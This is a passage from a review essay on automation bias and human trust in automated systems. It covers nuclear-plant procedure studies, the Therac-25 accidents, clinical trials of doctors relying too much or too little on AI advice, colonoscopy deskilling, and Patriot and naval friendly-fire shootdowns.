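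Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment did not test the model properly. The computerised procedure kept working when the valve failed, and a working aid might well help a crew manage a broken valve. The experimenters had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure. They assessed awareness by asking operators afterwards which plant measurements had been important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real difference. Operators did report that they cooperated less well with the automation and felt more out of the loop when more of the work was automated, as the model predicts.

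Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The extra data weaken the objection about the small sample but don't address the one about the valve.

Part of that disagreement is over what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have defined the term too narrowly. MCAS on the 737 MAX, for instance, worked as designed but acted on a false sensor reading. In the Halden experiment, the stuck valve similarly left the automated procedure unable to continue. The experiment is relevant to real plants because operators need to handle failures like these. But it gives little evidence of what a crew would do if the computer recommended the wrong step.

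Other simulator studies support the model only partly, if at all. In an experiment at a simulator owned by the French utility EDF, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers working alone, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge, although their summary table lists them as licensed operators. In 2009, crews at Halden supervised automation that took a plant from cold to half power. Experts identified 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track of what was happening, but closer analysis did not show the expected decline in performance. Hall and colleagues (2023) compared three types of computer-based procedure and found some performance benefits for versions that included plant indicators but not controls.

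The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that more automation necessarily makes trained crews worse at handling failures, but too limited to rule out that it sometimes does, especially when the automation itself is wrong.

### When the procedure computer is wrong

*Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator in which the computer incorrectly evaluated whether a step's conditions were met, lost its place in the procedure or stopped working.

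Bye reports that participants noticed the mistake when the computer displayed a red cross for a condition that was met, but missed it when the computer displayed a green tick for a condition that was not met. A red cross interrupts the work and gives people a reason to look at the plant's instruments, while a green tick lets them carry on.

These participants were not licensed operators. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's own training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not make this error. Their plant's written rules required them to work this way, and they had trained to do so. One crew is little evidence, but the result suggests an organisation can keep people checking an aid that is usually right. Bye also asks how much extra work this creates.

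Designers can try to make errors easier to see by showing what the automation is doing and why, which researchers call transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. In the first two, displays showed the workings of automation that controlled individual parts of the plant, and performance improved. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear. A display that helps operators follow a valve controller may therefore not help them supervise automation that carries out a whole procedure.

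"Transparent" can also mean that users hardly notice a system is there. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) puts MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, in this category because Boeing intended it to work without pilots thinking about it. In a reactor control room, the same design choice could hide the automation whose failure operators most need to recognise.

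*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes newer experiments on this danger, in which individual operators run a simulated small reactor. The automation may continue its task without detecting that a component has failed, or compensate for the failure so well that the operator can't see it. IFE (2024) listed a second experiment in this series for a meeting in May 2025.

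### Where nuclear plants use AI

Most automation in nuclear plants follows fixed rules and is not AI. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC grades possible uses by how much the machine decides. The scale runs from AI that provides information for a person to act on up to AI that decides and acts without human intervention. Document search belongs near the bottom and autonomous reactor control at the top.

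In an early example of AI document search, PG&E announced in November 2024 that it was installing a generative AI tool to help staff at its Diablo Canyon plant in California find information in the plant's technical records. It planned wider use for 2025. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to draft the engineering and safety reports that reactor licences require, with people reviewing the results.

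Someone who doubts a search tool's answer can open the source document, but an omission error, in which the tool fails to find a relevant procedure, is harder to notice. Depending on the task, a missed record may only waste an engineer's time, or it could leave a known defect out of a safety review.

Idaho researchers have used data from the Salem plant to train maintenance models to recognise early signs of faults in water pumps. The IFE (2025) programme for an October 2026 meeting includes a prototype digital twin (a computer model that mirrors real equipment) for detecting faults in steam generators. Some digital twins use machine learning, while others rely mainly on physics. If a model misses a failing pump, the plant's protection system should still respond, but that protection would be weaker if engineers also used the model to postpone the system's inspections.

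AI for the control room is at an earlier stage. Idaho has developed several versions of a system that diagnoses faults and recommends responses but, according to Skraaning and colleagues, does not carry them out. IFE's October 2026 programme also includes research on how operators work with procedures that adapt to the state of the plant. A presentation on the NRC's website describes the effect of automation and AI on human performance as the industry's greatest human-factors challenge or opportunity, and includes the question of whether plants will still need a person in the loop.

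The question is most pressing for small modular reactors, whose designers often propose more automation and fewer operators, sometimes with one crew running several reactors. Sweden's radiation safety authority (SSM) cautions in *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable data yet exist on these designs. The plant crew in Bye's follow-up checked every step and so avoided being misled, but a smaller crew watching several reactors would have less time to do that.

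## What happens when doctors rely too much or too little on AI?

The hospital staff who ran the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, had no independent reading of the dose, whereas a reactor operator who doubts one gauge can usually check another. The staff and the manufacturer kept trusting the machine's software after it had begun to injure patients. The Therac-25 was not AI, and its operators could overrule it only by stopping treatment. Most medical AI today gives advice that a doctor can reject, so doctors can harm patients by rejecting good advice as well as by following bad advice.

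### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines in the United States and Canada gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, with equipment in its path to convert it to X-rays and weaken it. If the strong beam fired without that equipment, it could burn through the patient.

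On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left most of that protection to software on the Therac-25. AECL excluded programming errors from its safety analysis, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

The machine often stopped with messages such as "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. After most stops, the operator could press the P key to continue. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times because the dose rate was low. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that overdosing a patient seemed virtually impossible.

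On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a patient for electron treatment. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e". The machine fired, then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units requested, so the operator pressed P to continue. The patient had felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help when the beam fired again. The operator could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, according to later simulations, instead of the prescribed 180, and died five months later.

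The beam was too intense for the detectors to measure, so the only number on the screen indicated too little radiation. A more suspicious operator might have prevented the second shot but not the first.

AECL had much more reason for doubt. In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received a severe overdose after an operator pressed P repeatedly while the display showed no dose. The company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and told hospitals its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the machine end treatment after such malfunctions, but the company only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of AECL's safety figure. The company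 told them an overdose was impossible.

Its engineers gave the same answer at Tyler and suggested an electrical fault. The clinic began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and the machine gave another patient an overdose that killed them within three weeks.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. It appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time, so the fault was more likely to affect a practised operator than a slow one. Before the first accident, the clinic had treated more than 500 patients without serious harm, but that record is statistically compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 170 per patient.

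The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses whenever a new class of students started making unusual corrections, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from firing. AECL eventually added an independent hardware shutdown to the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner credit the Therac-25's users with finding the problems and forcing the company to respond. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.

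### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can test how doctors respond to a faulty aid by planting mistakes in its advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into the standard categories that guide what happens next, such as a routine return visit or a biopsy. Each X-ray came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

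The first two columns of figures in the table show the percentage of X-rays that the radiologists rated correctly. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how many percentage points of accuracy each group would lose compared with having an aid that was always right.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Loss if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Loss if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
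| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 18 points | 1.2 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 17 points | 1.1 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11 points | 0.7 points |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. Experience helped, but even this group misjudged most of the 12 X-rays that the AI had labelled wrongly. Every X-ray came with a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged without one. Some mistakes also lead to an unnecessary test rather than a missed cancer.

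Doctors can still rely too much on AI after being trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered unaltered advice and scored 84.9% on average, while the rest were offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

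If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its score on the other three was about 23 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Why planted errors overstate the harm

How much accuracy doctors lose to wrong advice depends on how often the advice is wrong as well as on how they respond to it. Like the alarm experiments, these trials make rare events common enough to study, so the overall loss they measure does not apply to an aid that is wrong less often. If 2% of suggestions were wrong and the inexperienced radiologists responded to them in the same way, they would lose about one point of accuracy (last column of the table), not counting anything they might gain from the other 98%.

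Natural errors also tend to occur in different cases from those planted by experimenters. An experimenter can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, but real AI systems often fail on cases that doctors also find hard, so a doctor who agrees with the system's mistake might have made it anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often this happens by running their system in the background even when doctors could not see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were chosen to be difficult. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

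Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the system's help, compared with 62.3% without it. But the doctors without AI could not look anything up, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

People may check an AI less often when it is more reliable, so their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong could fall further in practice than in experiments with planted errors. There would, however, be far fewer such cases.

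### An AI that was usually right

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of lung cancer diagnosis in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from images of tissue. Each pathologist read every case twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's prediction and once without. The researchers did not plant errors in the predictions. Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4.

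The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The published figures allow an approximate count of what the pathologists did in each situation.

| | Pathologist right | Pathologist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | about 4,800 | about 340 | 5,144 |
| AI wrong | 26 | 94 | 120 |

In 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. If we count all wrong advice, that is an over-reliance rate of 78%, close to what Dratsch and colleagues found in inexperienced radiologists. But in 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only the other 12 diagnoses changed from right to the AI's wrong answer, while 477 changed from wrong to right.

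At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses could have been right without AI, so the 12 in which pathologists gave up a right answer for a wrong prediction make up at least 31% of those that were right at first. All eight pathologists read the same cases, so the 120 diagnoses probably come from only 15 images or sets of images, too few for a precise estimate. The pathologists' confidence also rose with AI, from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10, which could make a wrong answer harder to question later.

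In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. Performance generally improved with AI, but the experts abandoned correct first judgements after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

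### When doctors reject good advice

In the lung trial, most of the mistakes pathologists made with AI came from not accepting a correct prediction. They did this in about 340 readings, compared with 94 in which both they and the AI were wrong. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been 97.7% accurate. Their under-reliance rate was only about 7% and their over-reliance rate was high, but under-reliance caused more errors because the AI was right so often.

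This doesn't make copying the AI a safe policy, because the trial used selected cases with established answers, and a model can perform worse elsewhere. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on new patients for a separate task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the area under the curve fell from 0.975 to 0.849. Doctors who always copied the AI would not notice such a drop. But a hospital that counted only the errors caused by wrong advice would miss the larger loss in this trial.

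Researchers can measure how far people move towards advice when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 46%, the pathologist has moved three-tenths of the way towards the AI's estimate, giving its advice a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, when 0.5 would generally be reasonable. The experts in their study gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimates. In an earlier study, general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave AI advice a weight of 0.54.

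Giving an adviser's estimate a weight of 0.5 is best only if the person and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors. If D is the typical size of the doctor's errors and A that of the AI's, and the two estimates are independent and unbiased, the best weight for the AI's estimate is D² ÷ (D² + A²). A doctor whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI's should give its estimate a weight of 0.8. People usually stick close to their first answer, and they lose more accuracy by doing so as AI improves.

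In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some chest X-rays and patients' clinical histories for others. The histories improved the radiologists' judgements, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image and could be wrong for the same reason. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

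The best-known trial of chatbots in diagnosis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, which is now an older model. In late 2023, it tested 50 American doctors on up to six written cases each. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

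Doctors ignoring good advice is only part of the reason they scored 76% with GPT-4 while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, so some doctors may never have received answers as good as those the researchers got. Only 16% of the doctors used the chatbot every week, and another 16% had never used it. The 92% score is also based on just three attempts at the same six cases.

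Later work has been more favourable. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors with chatbots spent longer on cases and performed better on several patient-care tasks. AI models have also become much stronger since GPT-4. In a comparison reported by Medical Economics, a later OpenAI model, o3, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset. In another test, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors, though the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such tests exaggerate AI's lead over doctors in ordinary practice, but they suggest that rejecting its advice does more harm now than it did in 2023.

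### Should the doctor or the AI answer first?

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking for alternatives, while one who answers first may be reluctant to change their mind. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with them. After the doctor and the AI had each given a diagnosis, the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each possibility and invited discussion.

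| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its answer first or later. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher than those who saw it later.

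In the group that answered first, the researchers scored the answers doctors gave before and after the doctors saw the AI's. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, by a single point in all but one of those 12. The doctors gained much more than they lost, although a one-point error could matter a great deal to a particular patient.

When the doctor answered first, the system received that answer along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis unexpectedly moved towards it. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matched sample where the AI had not been given them. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Hospitals could avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's diagnoses.

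Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and doctors using conventional resources scored almost the same in both trials. Everett and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the way their system worked with doctors rather than to a better underlying model. That is plausible, but 39% of their doctors already used generative AI every week, more than twice the share in the earlier trial, so greater experience may also have helped. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI assistance has not improved open-ended diagnosis, but the review bases this on Goh and colleagues' trial and does not include Everett and colleagues' trial.

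### What happened to women in the Swedish screening trial

Scores on written cases don't measure whether patients fare better. The strongest evidence on that comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted the mammograms into those one radiologist would read and those that needed two. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

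This arrangement places a great deal of trust in the AI, because only one person reads an examination that the AI wrongly rates as low-risk when a cancer is present. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore looked at interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sánchez brings together the results from the trial's separate reports.

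| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found more cancers without a rise in false alarms and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, and fewer large ones.

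Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

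The researchers concluded that health services could consider adopting the method, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer (2026). The trial supports that conclusion for this system in a programme like Sweden's. It did not count how often radiologists followed the AI's mistakes, so it does not contradict the experiments with planted errors. Some radiologists may well have followed the AI's mistakes, but AI-supported reading still caught a larger share of cancers overall.

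### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Doctors may become worse at working without AI, even if it improves care while it is switched on. In medicine, the evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

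*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

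This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients before and after differed in several ways. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but this should have made the drop smaller, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. It was also unclear whether the later patients were assigned at random to examinations with or without AI. If doctors' choices or scheduling affected who was examined with AI, the patients examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find.

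Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) published a reply to the study in the same journal. Commentators disagreed about who was most at risk. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique argued that the best performers had declined the most. The evidence for this is weak, since Zhou notes that there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. Doctors with unusually high rates in one period also tend to have lower rates in the next by chance. Siddique added that cancer detection had not fallen. It was 0.8% before and 1.2% after, but 14 cancers in total were too few to reveal a small change.

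A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again, and measured the share in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
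|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The confidence intervals are consistent with a modest decline, but they make one as large as the Polish study's unlikely, at least for growths of this size. The Norwegian measure excludes smaller growths, which are easier to miss, so a less attentive doctor might overlook them first. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last period, and they may have improved enough with practice to hide a loss of skill.

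Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to AI marking suspicious areas may search less actively without it. In an earlier experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI. If that is the explanation, the Polish doctors had changed how they searched and could change back, rather than having lost their skill as Bainbridge feared. That would also fit the timing, since someone with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma in three months.

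Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their work without AI, although ordinary learning over that time could have masked one. So far, there is therefore better evidence that doctors' unaided performance can dip while they regularly use AI than that they permanently lose the ability to work alone.

A temporary dip would still matter to patients whose doctor has to work without AI that day, for instance because the equipment has failed. It could also distort trials of AI. Zhou gives average detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it across 44 randomised trials. If the same doctors worked in both groups, and using AI made them less thorough without it, part of that 8-point difference would come from worse unaided work. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility, but Zhou considers it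 hard to support without examining how each trial assigned its doctors. At Zhou's own hospital, a three-month trial found no significant improvement in detection with AI, and the unit stopped using the technology.

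## What happens when soldiers trust weapon and targeting systems?

An air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether a symbol on their screen is a missile coming towards them, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can usually order another test. The crew may kill people on their own side if they trust a false warning, or die themselves if they ignore a real one.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

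Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar tracks aircraft and missiles and whose computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of shooting down ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

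On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried it using IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired when they got no reply.

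The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, which made them so broad that an ordinary descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit did not show it. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because it did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the sky.

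The crew therefore had a label, a flight path and a missing reply. The computer had already used the flight path and the missing reply to produce the label, so anyone who took the lack of a reply as confirmation of the label was counting the same evidence twice.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. A crew could call the next battery in a minute but probably not in ten seconds. The longer time is better supported, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the shorter one in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles.

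Under the rule for acting on a warning, self-defence can justify firing on weak evidence. Suppose a real missile would kill ten soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Firing is then better than never firing if the chance of a real missile is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. But the crew could have waited a little, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

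According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats instead of learning to recognise false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The two findings can both be true, since the British inquiry counted those rules among the causes.

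### A false missile near Karbala

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery reported an incoming missile, the command post also designated the track as a missile, and a second battery then detected it and decided it was the target. Each report made the other crews more confident. But the crews worked within the same system and heard each other's reports, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent sightings. Reactor designers avoid relying on identical sensors to guard against the same weakness.

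Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. In his account, the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. If Hawley is right, the officer either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the system was in, much as the Asiana crew misunderstood their autothrottle. His account would also mean that a precaution added after the first shootdown helped cause the second.

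Hawley also believes that the operators never mistook the jet for a missile. In this account, radar interference created a track where there was nothing. The Patriot missile, which has its own seeker for the last part of its flight, searched for a target there and found the F/A-18.

### Why the crews believed the screen

Hawley traces the crews' trust to choices the Army made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it has to distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in 1991 they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Afterwards the Army was very pleased with it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

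The Army then cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that the training courses never covered these results. Crews became good at routine drills, which made them feel ready for combat. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The complacency experiments suggest that it is hard to check a system well under those conditions.

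Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and so has some stake in the explanation. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews were trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged enemy ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false. About 60 batteries were deployed, so each flight gave the system many chances to make that mistake.

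American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, and two were friendly aircraft. That is 18%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The computer had classified ten of the targets as ballistic missiles, and was right about nine. It had classified the other, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. The crews' trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, because a good record with ballistic missiles was no reason to believe the computer about a different kind of target.

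*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the Pentagon buys software. It argues that decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the 2003 shootdowns, without denying that operators made mistakes. The Tornado case largely supports this. Better training might have persuaded the crew to wait, but narrower criteria would have kept the system from classifying the aircraft as a missile.

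Trusting Patriot also saved lives. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

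By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching operators how to question its classifications. Hawley thought their training was still too short. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Failed equipment on USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft there more than 200 times. In the early hours of 22 December, the cruiser fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

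The Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. According to Air Force Times, the Navy's investigation found that equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked only intermittently, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was out. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and did not restore it until shortly before firing. Observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier, and the two jets were tagged "unknown".

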